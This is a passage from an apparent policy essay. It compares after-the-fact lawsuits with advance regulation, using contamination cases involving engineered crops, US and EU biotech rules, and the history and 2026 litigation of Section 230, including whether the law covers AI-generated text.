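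LibertyLink rice, which tolerates a weedkiller, caused a larger loss with even less sign of injury. Aventis had tested one variety in fields until 2001 and never sought permission to sell it. Bayer bought the business in 2002. In August 2006 USDA announced that traces of the variety had turned up in the ordinary American rice supply. Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice, the European Union demanded tests, and prices fell. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle the claims of about 11,000 farmers. USDA investigated but could not establish how the rice had spread, and it took no enforcement action.

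StarLink maize and LibertyLink rice were both already subject to advance rules, so these cases test whether lawsuits can deal with the harm when such a rule fails, rather than what happens when a technology is left unregulated. EPA had identified the possible allergy before StarLink went on sale, but it wrongly assumed that farmers and grain handlers could keep feed maize out of human food. It afterwards stopped approving crops for feed alone. LibertyLink rice escaped from a regulated field trial.

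### Why damages worked, and the harms they would miss

Lawsuits worked well here for reasons that Shavell's model would predict. Each engineered variety carries inserted DNA at a particular place in its genome, so a laboratory could identify the product and therefore the company. Both companies were large enough to pay, and the losses had a market price. The LibertyLink settlement averaged up to $68,000 per farmer, which made the claims well worth bringing, and lawyers could combine thousands of them.

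American courts often refuse damages for a purely financial loss, such as a fall in prices, if the defendant has not injured anyone or damaged their property. This rule nearly blocked the farmers' claims in the StarLink litigation. The judge let farmers proceed with their claims if StarLink maize had physically contaminated their crops or the grain they were stored with. Farmers whose harvest was clean but sold for a lower price had a much weaker claim.

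A company's ability to pay mattered too. In 2002, remnants of maize engineered to produce a pharmaceutical protein contaminated soybeans in Nebraska, and the government bought and destroyed about 500,000 bushels. ProdiGene, the small company responsible, paid a $250,000 fine and agreed to repay roughly $3 million. Contamination on the scale of LibertyLink would have cost far more than ProdiGene could pay.

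These payments are weaker evidence about physical harm. Farmers lost money mainly because foreign governments and buyers rejected the crop, and nobody showed that the rice had hurt anyone. The seed company Syngenta later agreed to pay $1.51 billion after China turned away shipments containing maize that American regulators had already cleared. Much of the loss in such cases arises because another country requires prior approval, so the cases cannot show how well damages would work if no country required it.

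Ecologists had worried about different harms. In a 1989 report for the Ecological Society of America, James Tiedje and colleagues argued that regulators should look at an organism's traits and the environment it would enter. They were concerned that an organism can reproduce, spread and pass its genes to wild relatives, so a small release could grow. The framework's definition of a pathogen would not cover an organism that harmed an ecosystem by crowding out other species.

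Lawsuits handle this kind of harm poorly, as a later case involving an engineered grass showed. Scotts, a lawn-care company, and Monsanto developed a creeping bentgrass for golf courses that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate. It escaped from trials in Oregon in 2003, and government scientists found that its pollen had fertilised plants up to 21 kilometres away. Scotts paid a $500,000 civil penalty in 2007. The grass still grows along irrigation canals in parts of Oregon and Idaho, where glyphosate no longer controls it. The source was traceable and the company solvent, but a wild grass has no market price and no owner who can sue over it, and compensation would not have removed the engineered grass.

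Weeds that have evolved resistance to glyphosate are even harder for a court to deal with. They spread because millions of farmers used the same weedkiller on tolerant crops year after year, so no single sale or spraying caused the large cost to agriculture.

### The SECURE rule and its vacatur

APHIS decided which engineered plants to regulate mainly by whether the developer had used a plant pest. In the 1980s this test covered nearly every engineered crop, because the usual way to insert a gene was with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes plant disease. APHIS adjusted its 1987 rules six times before 2020 (Federal Register, 2025). It exempted some laboratory organisms and created a quicker notification route for field trials, but later closed that route to plants that make industrial compounds.

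The pest test was once a reasonable proxy for risk, but it came to measure mostly the choice of laboratory method. In 2011 APHIS found that it had no power over a glyphosate-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass, because Scotts had made it without any plant-pest DNA. Gene editing further weakened the link between the test and risk, since it can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point and leave no foreign DNA behind. By 2020 APHIS had concluded that newer methods could produce plants that pose a pest risk without using a pest (Federal Register 2020).

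The SECURE rule of May 2020 replaced this test. It exempted a plant with a single change that conventional breeding could also have produced: the change left when a cell repairs a cut in its DNA without a template, the substitution of one DNA letter, or the introduction of a gene already found in the plant's breeding pool. It also exempted plants with the same combination of species, trait and biological mechanism as one APHIS had already reviewed. Developers could decide for themselves whether an exemption applied, and written confirmation was optional. Other plants went through a status review. According to the Congressional Research Service, USDA reported that the new process shortened certain reviews to an average of about 41 days. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and gene-edited plants would escape oversight.

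Farm and conservation groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal court in California vacated the rule, cancelling its legal effect. According to National Law Review's *District Court Grants Summary Judgment in Part to Plaintiffs* (2024), the court held that APHIS had acted arbitrarily by leaving its power over noxious weeds out of the rule and by adopting the conventional-breeding exemptions. The court rejected other claims against USDA, including the claim that self-assessment unlawfully handed public authority to private companies.

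The power to regulate noxious weeds matters more to the ecological argument than the power to regulate plant pests. A plant pest injures other plants, for example by infecting them, whereas a noxious weed may do damage simply by growing where it is unwanted. In January 2017 APHIS proposed to examine both kinds of risk, but its final rule dropped weeds, the risk most relevant to cases like the escaped bentgrass.

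APHIS justified the exemptions by reasoning that a change that ordinary breeders could make is unlikely to create extra risk. This is a sensible starting point, given how long people have bred plants, but ordinary breeding can also produce weedy or herbicide-tolerant plants. A regulator that exempts a group because it resembles something familiar still has to explain why the familiar thing is safe enough. The court that ruled on the exemptions did not find that any exempt plant was dangerous.

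The vacatur brought back the pest test, so a developer who uses no pest DNA can again ask APHIS to confirm that a gene-edited plant falls outside the rules. A plant that contains pest DNA needs a permit or notification for field trials and a successful petition before unrestricted sale, even if its trait is well understood. APHIS (2024) confirmed that decisions and permits issued before the ruling remain valid.

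USDA has since tried to recover some of the lost exemptions while keeping the old structure. In July 2025 it stopped preparing environmental reviews for these petitions, as AgbioInvestor's *USDA APHIS Updates GM Deregulation Decision Process* (2025) reports. The argument is that APHIS must by law release a plant once it finds that the plant is not a pest, so an environmental review could not change the decision. That may be legally correct, but the change removes one of the few places where the agency examined wider ecological effects.

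On 15 May 2026, USDA asked the public whether its rules should continue to distinguish engineered organisms from conventional ones, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026). A narrower rule reached the White House for review on 8 June. Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026) quotes the official plan, which would exempt plants and microbes that EPA already regulates and products that USDA has already cleared. Each new insertion of a gene currently needs its own petition, even when the resulting product is the same. Slides from APHIS list ending these repeat reviews among the main aims.

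Meanwhile the old process continues. On 28 August 2026 APHIS announced that it had deregulated an American chestnut engineered to tolerate the blight that nearly wiped out the species (Bergeson, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*, 2026). In November it was taking comments on a petition to deregulate an engineered maize (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026). The chestnut is meant to spread through wild forests, so the main question about it is ecological, but the legal test is still whether it poses a greater plant-pest risk than an ordinary chestnut.

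### Europe: prior approval and the moratorium

European law has the opposite default: under the 1990 directive and its 2001 replacement, anyone who wants to release or sell a genetically modified organism must first submit a risk assessment and obtain consent. This requirement is close to the stronger versions of the precautionary principle. The law covers an organism because of the technique used to modify it, whatever the product is for.

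Approval also depended on politics. The Community stopped approving new crops in October 1998, and for nearly six years a company could satisfy the scientific reviewers and still receive no decision. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block further approvals until stricter labelling and tracing rules existed. No law established this moratorium. After the EU adopted those rules, the European Commission ended the moratorium in May 2004 by authorising imports of an engineered sweetcorn. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006 that the moratorium had caused "undue delay".

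For decades breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, and then kept the useful plants. European law exempts this method because of its long safety record. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms from newer mutation techniques, such as gene editing, fall within the law on genetically modified organisms, as the European Commission notes. A plant with one deliberate edit therefore needed full authorisation, while a plant with many unknown random changes did not. The ruling is defensible as a reading of the statute, which reserved the exemption for methods with a track record, but it is hard to defend as a way of sorting plants by risk.

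EU lawmakers took almost eight years to change the result. Regulation 2026/1388, which they adopted on 17 June 2026, covers plants that breeders make by targeted mutation or by adding genes from the plant's own breeding pool. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises the regulation's two categories. Category 1 contains plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. These plants are exempt from the rules for genetically modified organisms once an authority has verified that they qualify. Category 2 contains the rest, which still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

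Category 1 closely resembles the exemption that APHIS lost in court, but with more safeguards. Developers must obtain verification before sale, whereas confirmation was optional under SECURE. A plant cannot enter category 1 if its intended traits include herbicide tolerance or the production of a known insecticide, however simple the edit. This exclusion addresses one of the main ecological worries about engineered crops, and the American exemptions had no equivalent. Sellers must label category 1 seed, organic farmers may not use it, and authorities can take emergency measures if a plant later seems likely to pose a serious risk.

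The boundary between the categories remains disputed. Inf'OGM, a French site critical of engineered crops, attacked the Council's earlier negotiating text for allowing up to 20 modifications in each basic set of chromosomes. Wheat has six such sets, so by the site's count the limit would be 120. The site also objected that a laboratory could delete a huge stretch of DNA and count this as one modification. These are fair criticisms of counting changes, since the number of changes is a poor guide to their effects, but they also apply to conventional breeding, which can alter far more DNA without any count.

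Gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until the new regime applies on 17 July 2028. Europe will by then have taken ten years from the court ruling to move a group of plants out of full prior approval. According to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026), officials still have to decide what evidence will show that a plant belongs in category 1. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that the reform also leaves out gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms.

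### Cultivation, cost and safety

The two systems led to very different use of engineered crops. American farmers now plant engineered varieties on more than 90% of their maize, soybean and cotton land. EU farmers grow only one engineered crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810 that the EU approved in 1998. Nearly all of it grows in Spain and Portugal. ISAAA, which promotes agricultural biotechnology, estimated that engineered crops covered 71.5 million hectares in the United States in 2019 and about 112,000 hectares in Spain and Portugal combined.

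Prior approval doesn't fully explain this gap. European shoppers and supermarkets were hostile to engineered food, so farmers had little reason to grow crops they might not be able to sell. Since 2015 national governments have also been able to ban a crop that the EU has approved, and more than half of them quickly did so. Europe's system has held back the growing of engineered crops far more than their use, and Europe still imports large amounts of engineered soybeans to feed its livestock.

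The best-known cost figures come from a 2011 survey that the consultancy Phillips McDougall carried out for the seed industry. It found that developing a new engineered trait and bringing it to market took about 13 years and cost $136 million on average, including about $35 million for regulatory tests and registration. An earlier study by Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, based on company data, put the cost of regulatory compliance for an engineered maize at roughly $6 million to $15 million. Both figures cover approvals in several countries, so neither isolates the cost of European caution. A large seed company can absorb such costs, but a university with a disease-resistant vegetable often can't, so the crop never reaches the market, which is the kind of invisible loss that Thierer worries about.

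The most thorough review of the safety of engineered crops is the 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It found no substantiated evidence that foods from the engineered crops then on sale were less safe than conventional foods. As a rough natural experiment, the committee also compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, kidney disease and other conditions in the United States and Canada with those in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten much less engineered food. It found no sign of harm. Comparisons of whole countries can easily miss a small effect, since diets and medical care differ in many other ways, but they would probably have revealed a large one.

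The report found no conclusive evidence that the crops themselves had caused environmental problems, though it treated resistant weeds as a serious agricultural problem. It also acknowledged that cause and effect are hard to establish for slow ecological changes. The reassuring evidence is therefore stronger for food, where scientists can compare products in a laboratory, than for the spread of genes and weeds that ecologists feared.

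This record supports the American decision to rely on existing laws, but it can't show that the reviews under those laws were unnecessary. APHIS reviewed almost every major engineered crop on American farms before unrestricted planting, EPA also reviewed the insect-resistant ones, and developers usually consulted FDA. Exporters also needed prior approval from European, Japanese and Chinese regulators. Only plants that needed no federal review at all, such as the bluegrass and many gene-edited crops, would test complete restraint. They are few and mostly recent, and because they needed no review, no one is required to monitor them systematically.

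## Internet platforms and Section 230

The companies behind StarLink maize and LibertyLink rice paid large sums because farmers and consumers could sue them. American internet platforms have faced much less pressure from lawsuits. Congress never required a licence or prior approval for websites that carry other people's messages, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocked most civil claims against them over the content of those messages.

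### The problem Congress wanted to fix

American defamation law treats publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper is responsible for the letters it prints, while a bookshop is generally responsible for a defamatory book only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in it. In the early 1990s it was unclear whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor. A federal court decided in 1991 that CompuServe was like a bookshop, because it did not review what appeared in its forums.

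Its rival Prodigy did review posts, and this turned out to be a legal mistake. In 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy's financial message board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. Prodigy had advertised a family-friendly service, screened posts for offensive words and appointed board leaders to enforce its guidelines. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge ruled that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, potentially liable for posts that nobody at the company had read. (Two of the brokerage's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

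A service that wanted to avoid lawsuits now had a reason to moderate nothing. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, identifies this "perverse incentive" as a particular concern of Congress. Congressmen Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote a correction, which the House of Representatives adopted 420 to 4.

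Subsection (c)(2) of the law addresses Prodigy's problem by protecting a service from liability for removing, in good faith, material that it considers objectionable. Subsection (c)(1) is broader and prevents courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* explains that a company using this defence must show that it provides or uses an online service, that the claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from another party.

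Section 230's immunity has never covered federal crimes, intellectual property or communications privacy, and the author of a post remains fully liable. But the law's stated purposes include keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", so Congress was discouraging advance regulation while removing remedies.

### *Zeran v. AOL* and the loss of liability after notice

The text of subsection (c)(1) left open whether a service could be liable for defamatory material it knew about. Under that text, a service was not a publisher, but a bookshop isn't a publisher either, and a bookshop can be liable once it knows about a defamatory book. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, settled the question in 1997.

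Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" and gave the home phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran complained to AOL, which removed the post, but more appeared. Within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, including some death threats. He never found out who posted the advertisements, and he sued AOL for being too slow to remove them.

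The court held that a distributor is just one type of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran's complaints. It feared that if services were liable after notice, they would have to investigate every complaint quickly, and the safe response would usually be to delete the post, whether or not it was defamatory.

This fear has a sound economic basis. Suppose a post earns its host one cent in advertising, and a complaint about it has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a $50,000 judgment. The expected cost of keeping the post is $5, so the host deletes it, although 9,999 out of 10,000 such posts would cause no liability. The host ignores the post's value to its author and readers because it doesn't receive that value. This problem doesn't arise in Shavell's basic model, where only the party taking care bears the cost of it.

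The ruling still had severe consequences for victims. Matthew Herrick, a New York man, alleged that his former boyfriend had used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than 1,000 strangers to his home and workplace, and that Grindr had failed to act on about 100 complaints. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of most of his claims in 2019. No court heard evidence about what Grindr could have done or what it would have cost.

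For the claims it covers, Section 230 therefore prevented courts from holding platforms liable for these harms. In Shavell's terms, it reduced the chance of a successful lawsuit against the platform to zero, regardless of how much money the platform had or how well it understood the danger. Victims could still sue whoever wrote the post, but that person was often anonymous or judgment-proof.

Thierer expects the common law to deal with harms as they arise, but he has also called Section 230 the greatest of all internet laws. These positions are hard to reconcile because Section 230 removes a common-law remedy, and a government can't justify forgoing advance regulation by relying on a remedy it has removed.

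### Protection that ends on notice

Congress could have protected hosts without going this far, and two years later it did so for copyright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a host from damages for a user's infringement until the host learns of it, usually through a formal complaint. The host must then remove the material promptly or lose the protection. The European Union's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 applied a similar rule to nearly all unlawful content and barred governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything users post. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 kept both rules and added detailed procedures for complaints.

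| Law | Claims or content covered | Position of the host after a valid complaint | Safeguard against false complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996) | Most civil claims over users' posts | Still protected | None needed |
| US copyright law (1998) | Copyright infringement | Must remove promptly or lose protection | User can object; material returns unless the complainant sues |
| e-Commerce Directive (2000) | Most unlawful content | Must remove promptly or lose protection | Left to national law |
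| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Intimate images published without consent | Must remove within 48 hours | No procedure for the user to object |

If a host loses protection, a court will apply the ordinary law and may still find the host not liable.

Notice-based systems lead to wrongful removals, as the Fourth Circuit predicted. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom placed an out-of-copyright text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli with ten hosting companies. It then complained on behalf of an invented copyright society, and seven of the ten removed the text. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample from a set of more than 108 million copyright requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% of the requests targeted material that did not match the work supposedly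 copied, and more than a quarter were of doubtful validity for other reasons.

A 4% rate of plain error is a real problem at that volume, but it doesn't justify ignoring the other 96%. A notice rule therefore needs penalties for false complaints and a way for users to object. It also works best when the host can recognise the unlawful material. A host can identify a copied film fairly easily, but has little means of knowing whether a stranger's accusation of fraud is true.

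### Evidence on investment and growth

Supporters of Section 230 credit it with much of the growth of the American internet industry. The claim is plausible but very hard to test. The law took effect everywhere in the United States at once, before Google or Facebook existed, so there is no group of American companies without its protection to compare them with.

Researchers have therefore used substitutes. The economist Josh Lerner studied a 2008 ruling involving the cable company Cablevision that reduced the copyright risk of storing recordings for customers remotely. He compared venture capital investment in cloud computing in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling. American companies received an estimated $728 million to $1.3 billion more over two and a half years than they would have if investment had followed the European trend. The study compared actual investments,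 but a technology industry association paid for it, and other events in 2008, most obviously the financial crisis, could have affected the two regions differently.

The consultancy Booz & Company asked about 200 American early-stage investors in 2011 how they would respond to various copyright rules. Making websites liable for what users upload would have reduced the number of interested angel investors by 81%. Google funded the survey, and investors have good reason to overstate how badly they would react to a rule they dislike. In a 2017 report for an industry association, the consultancy NERA estimated that weakening liability protections would eliminate 425,000 American jobs and reduce annual output by $44 billion. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how companies would respond.

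Another approach is to compare the American and European regimes. In 2019 the Copia Institute, a think tank founded by the technology writer Mike Masnick, reported that American internet companies were about five times as likely as European ones to raise more than $10 million. But the United States also has deeper venture capital markets and a large population with one main language, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from Section 230.

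There is also evidence that platforms can grow without complete protection. YouTube's most dangerous early legal threat was over copyright, where protection is conditional. Viacom, a media company, sued it for $1 billion in 2007, but YouTube still became the world's largest video site. Facebook and Google grew very large in Europe under a rule that removes protection once a host is put on notice. The studies support giving young companies a clear and limited liability rule, but none isolates the extra benefit of protecting a host that knows about a specific harm and does nothing.

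### Evidence on harm

Research on the harm done by platforms is better designed, but it mostly measures the effects of social media rather than of immunity. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's expansion to American colleges, which it opened to one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. They compared students who had access with students who did not, and found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of student mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The effect on an average student was small, about a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job, but Facebook reached a great many students.

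An experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, published in 2020, points to the same conclusion. They paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The users' reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they knew less about the news. Neither study examined young teenagers or today's video feeds. With an average effect of this size, a few people could still suffer serious harm of the kind that leads to lawsuits.

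The closest test of liability comes from Germany. From 2018, the NetzDG law required large platforms to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared places where many people followed the far right on social media with places where few did, before and after the law. They estimate that it reduced hate crimes against refugees by 1% for each standard deviation of far-right social media use. Posts about refugees also became less hateful. The effect on crime is modest, and the law relied on fines rather than damages, but the result is evidence that a duty to act on complaints can reduce offline harm.

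### The 2018 exception for sex trafficking

Congress made its first substantial cut to Section 230 in 2018, 22 years after passing it. Backpage, a classified advertising site, ran many ads for prostitution, some of them for trafficked children. In 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by three young women who said that traffickers had sold them through the site when they were minors. The court thought Section 230 required the dismissal and that any remedy had to come from Congress.

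The resulting law, usually called FOSTA, lets victims bring certain federal trafficking claims against websites and allows states to prosecute websites for equivalent crimes. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Two days after the Senate passed the bill, and before the president signed it, Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section. The company said it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. Most people who used the section were doing nothing unlawful, so the closure is a clear case of the excessive removal that the Fourth Circuit feared.

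The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal charge only once. They had found older charges, such as racketeering and money laundering, more dependable. One person had sought damages under the new civil provision, and a court had dismissed the case. Federal agents had seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law, using powers they already had. The auditors also found that the market had since scattered across many sites, some hosted abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence.

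Sex workers reported serious side effects from FOSTA. In a survey by the advocacy group Hacking//Hustling, 72% of 98 online respondents said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents volunteered, and the survey can't separate the law's effects from those of Backpage's closure, so these numbers do not measure how FOSTA affected sex workers in general. There is no good evidence that FOSTA reduced trafficking.

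In 2022, the Ninth Circuit made suits under the trafficking exception harder to win by ruling, in a case against Reddit, that victims must show that the website's own conduct violated the criminal trafficking statute. A site that merely ignored trafficking by its users was still protected. FOSTA thus frightened cautious companies but gave most victims little they could use. A narrower rule, requiring a site to remove a specific advertisement after credible notice that it involved a child, would have addressed the Backpage problem more directly.

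### Design claims and the 2026 verdicts

Lawyers also got around Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of the posts on it. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road after reaching 123 miles per hour. One of them had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed the phone's speed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let the parents' claim proceed, because Snap could have removed the filter without monitoring anybody's messages.

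Recommendations are harder to classify, since they combine a company's software with other people's content. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after TikTok showed her a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit allowed her mother to sue over the recommendation. The Supreme Court had recently suggested that a platform's selection of videos is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, and the Third Circuit reasoned that, if so, the selection can't also be purely somebody else's information.

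Other courts still treat recommendations as publishing, though some of their judges are uneasy about it. In a 2026 Ninth Circuit case, one judge wrote that if precedent had not bound her, she would have limited Section 230 to traditional decisions such as whether to publish or withdraw a post (Forster, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*).

Congress chose a more direct approach for intimate images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that do not. The removal rule is partly advance regulation, because platforms must set up a procedure for handling requests before anyone has complained.

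The first jury verdict in the current litigation over social media addiction came in Los Angeles in March 2026. A 20-year-old woman, identified in court as KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found negligence by Meta and YouTube to be a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

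Meta argues that the woman was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some force, since autoplay holds people's attention only if there is something worth watching. But a company can limit autoplay or night-time notifications without examining posts. Asking whether a company could change a feature this way seems a workable way to separate design from publishing. It is also close to the Ninth Circuit's test, under which Section 230 bars a claim if the underlying duty would require the company to monitor what users post.

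Lawsuits by state governments led to larger sums. In March, a jury ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million in civil penalties (Claims Journal, *US Supreme Court Denies Meta’s Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, 2026). In August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company would also cap young users' daily time, stop push notifications during school hours, strengthen age verification and restrict harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm.

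These terms resemble design regulations, except that they bind one company and came from negotiation instead of public rule-making. Some of them concern content, so Section 230 might have prevented a court from ordering them. The states had also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, a claim that doesn't depend on what users post. The settlement therefore doesn't clearly show what platforms owe for harmful design.

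### Early dismissal

On 10 August, a few weeks before the settlement, the Ninth Circuit had refused to hear an early appeal by Meta and TikTok against the trial judge's refusal to dismiss many of the claims in the same group of cases. The court ruled that Section 230 "provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit". In law, "immunity from suit" means a right to avoid the trial itself. Without that right, a company that fails to get a case dismissed must usually wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. Section 230 is still an immunity in the broader sense of a rule that removes remedies.

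Masnick attacked the decision in his Techdirt article *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), arguing that the law protects speech mainly by getting bad cases thrown out as early as possible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also considers the result "absurd" and contrary to the law's text and aims. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the plaintiffs, gives the conventional answer that a separate appeal on each disputed decision would let the parties make cases longer and more expensive almost without limit.

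The criticism is somewhat overstated. Trial judges can still dismiss a claim at the start, and the judge in this litigation had found that Section 230 was "a fairly significant limitation" on the claims. Another appeals court reached the same conclusion about early appeals in 2016, without obvious damage to the internet. The ruling mainly hurts a company whose trial judge makes a mistake, because the company must now pay for the whole case before anyone can correct the error.

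How much that matters depends on the company. Engine, which campaigns for start-ups, has estimated that winning an early dismissal costs between $15,000 and $80,000, while a case that goes further can cost half a million dollars or more. Meta could easily afford either sum, but the larger one could force a small forum to close.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, defends Section 230 in *Reflections on Section 230’s Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary* (2026), published on his blog. He accepts that the First Amendment would protect much of the same speech, but his main argument is that Section 230 does so faster and more predictably. A host that expects to win quickly can keep a lawful but unwelcome post online, such as a harsh review of a local business. It can also remove abuse without fearing a lawsuit from the abuser. Courts have cited the law in more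 than 1,700 cases, and many other disputes never reach court.

Dismissals under Section 230 were not always early. David Ardia's 2010 study of 184 decisions found that courts took nearly a year on average to rule that Section 230 applied, and that more than a third of the claims survived the defence. Goldman's point still holds for the simplest cases, but courts could dismiss weak claims quickly without also dismissing strong ones. A law could keep early dismissal for hosts that had no notice or that responded reasonably to notice, and let the other cases continue.

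### Courts that did not learn, and a law that was hard to change

Carson (2026) makes the opposing case in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, which a Senate committee heard in March. Carson, a former congressman, leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He accepts that subsection (c)(2) was a reasonable answer to the Prodigy ruling, but he objects to subsection (c)(1), which he says either went too far from the start or became too broad after *Zeran*. Either way, he argues, the law caused two kinds of stagnation.

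Judges normally work out what reasonable care means by deciding cases, and companies learn from each decision what the law requires. When a judge dismisses a case under Section 230 because a user wrote the post, nobody decides whether the platform behaved reasonably. Thirty years after Section 230 was enacted, American courts still have few precedents about how quickly a platform should respond to a stalking victim or what it should tell parents about an addictive feature. The trial judge in the Meta cases described some of the failure-to-warn claims as "novel", although Facebook had been operating for about two decades. Kolstad and colleagues' reasoning implies that companies facing such unclear standards may well take too little care.

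The other was in legislatures. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, so states could not easily try alternatives, and Carson argues that the political consensus needed to change the federal law proved nearly impossible to build. Congress passed the law when about 7% of Americans had internet access. By the time the harms were widely known, some of the largest companies in the world had organised their businesses around it. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, except that the law became hard to change as well as the technology.

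Carson's claim needs qualifying. Congress has cut the law back twice, in 2018 and 2025, and Goldman expects that a bill to repeal it entirely would pass by an overwhelming margin if it reached a vote. The obstacle seems to be disagreement over a replacement. Many Republicans want platforms to remove less and many Democrats want them to remove more, so members of both parties who dislike the law can still prefer it to the other side's proposal. Both cuts concerned sexual exploitation, where the two parties largely agree. Judges have made the broader correction by narrowing their own earlier rulings, though Congress could have narrowed those rulings itself at any time.

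Cox and Wyden deny that they wrote Section 230 for an infant industry. They say they wrote it because it was implausible to make every website monitor all its users' posts, and that this is even less plausible now. They are right about the volume of posts. But their argument supports a ban on general monitoring duties, which the EU has had since 2000. It does not explain why a platform should stay immune from liability after someone has shown it a particular harmful post.

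An expiry date might have avoided some of this. If Congress had granted the protection for only ten years, supporters would have had to defend it again in 2006, when social media was still small. Instead, opponents have had to assemble a majority to change it. A 2024 proposal would have ended Section 230 at a fixed date to force a replacement, but by then many businesses and users depended on it. Carson applies the lesson to proposals that would block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, arguing that immunity is especially hard to withdraw from an industry that has grown rich under it.

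### Text that a model generates

Section 230 protects a company only against claims over information that "another" party provided. It defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A chatbot's answer seems to fall outside the protection, since the company selected the training data, adjusted the model and deployed it. Carson reads the text this way, and Reason reports that Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, does too. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing, according to GZERO Media.

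AI companies have not argued very hard that Section 230 protects them. Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI did not raise it in a lawsuit over its companion chatbots. Character.AI was well advised, so it probably left out the defence because it was weak, though it may also have disliked the publicity.

The most informative rulings so far concern fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), also on Goldman's blog, describes two cases that a federal judge in California decided on the same day in March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text and generated images from the fraudsters' instructions. The judge refused to apply Section 230 because the new language was Meta's own creation, even though the fraudsters had inspired it. In *Suddeth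 v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's software had spread the advertisements, and Section 230 barred their claims.

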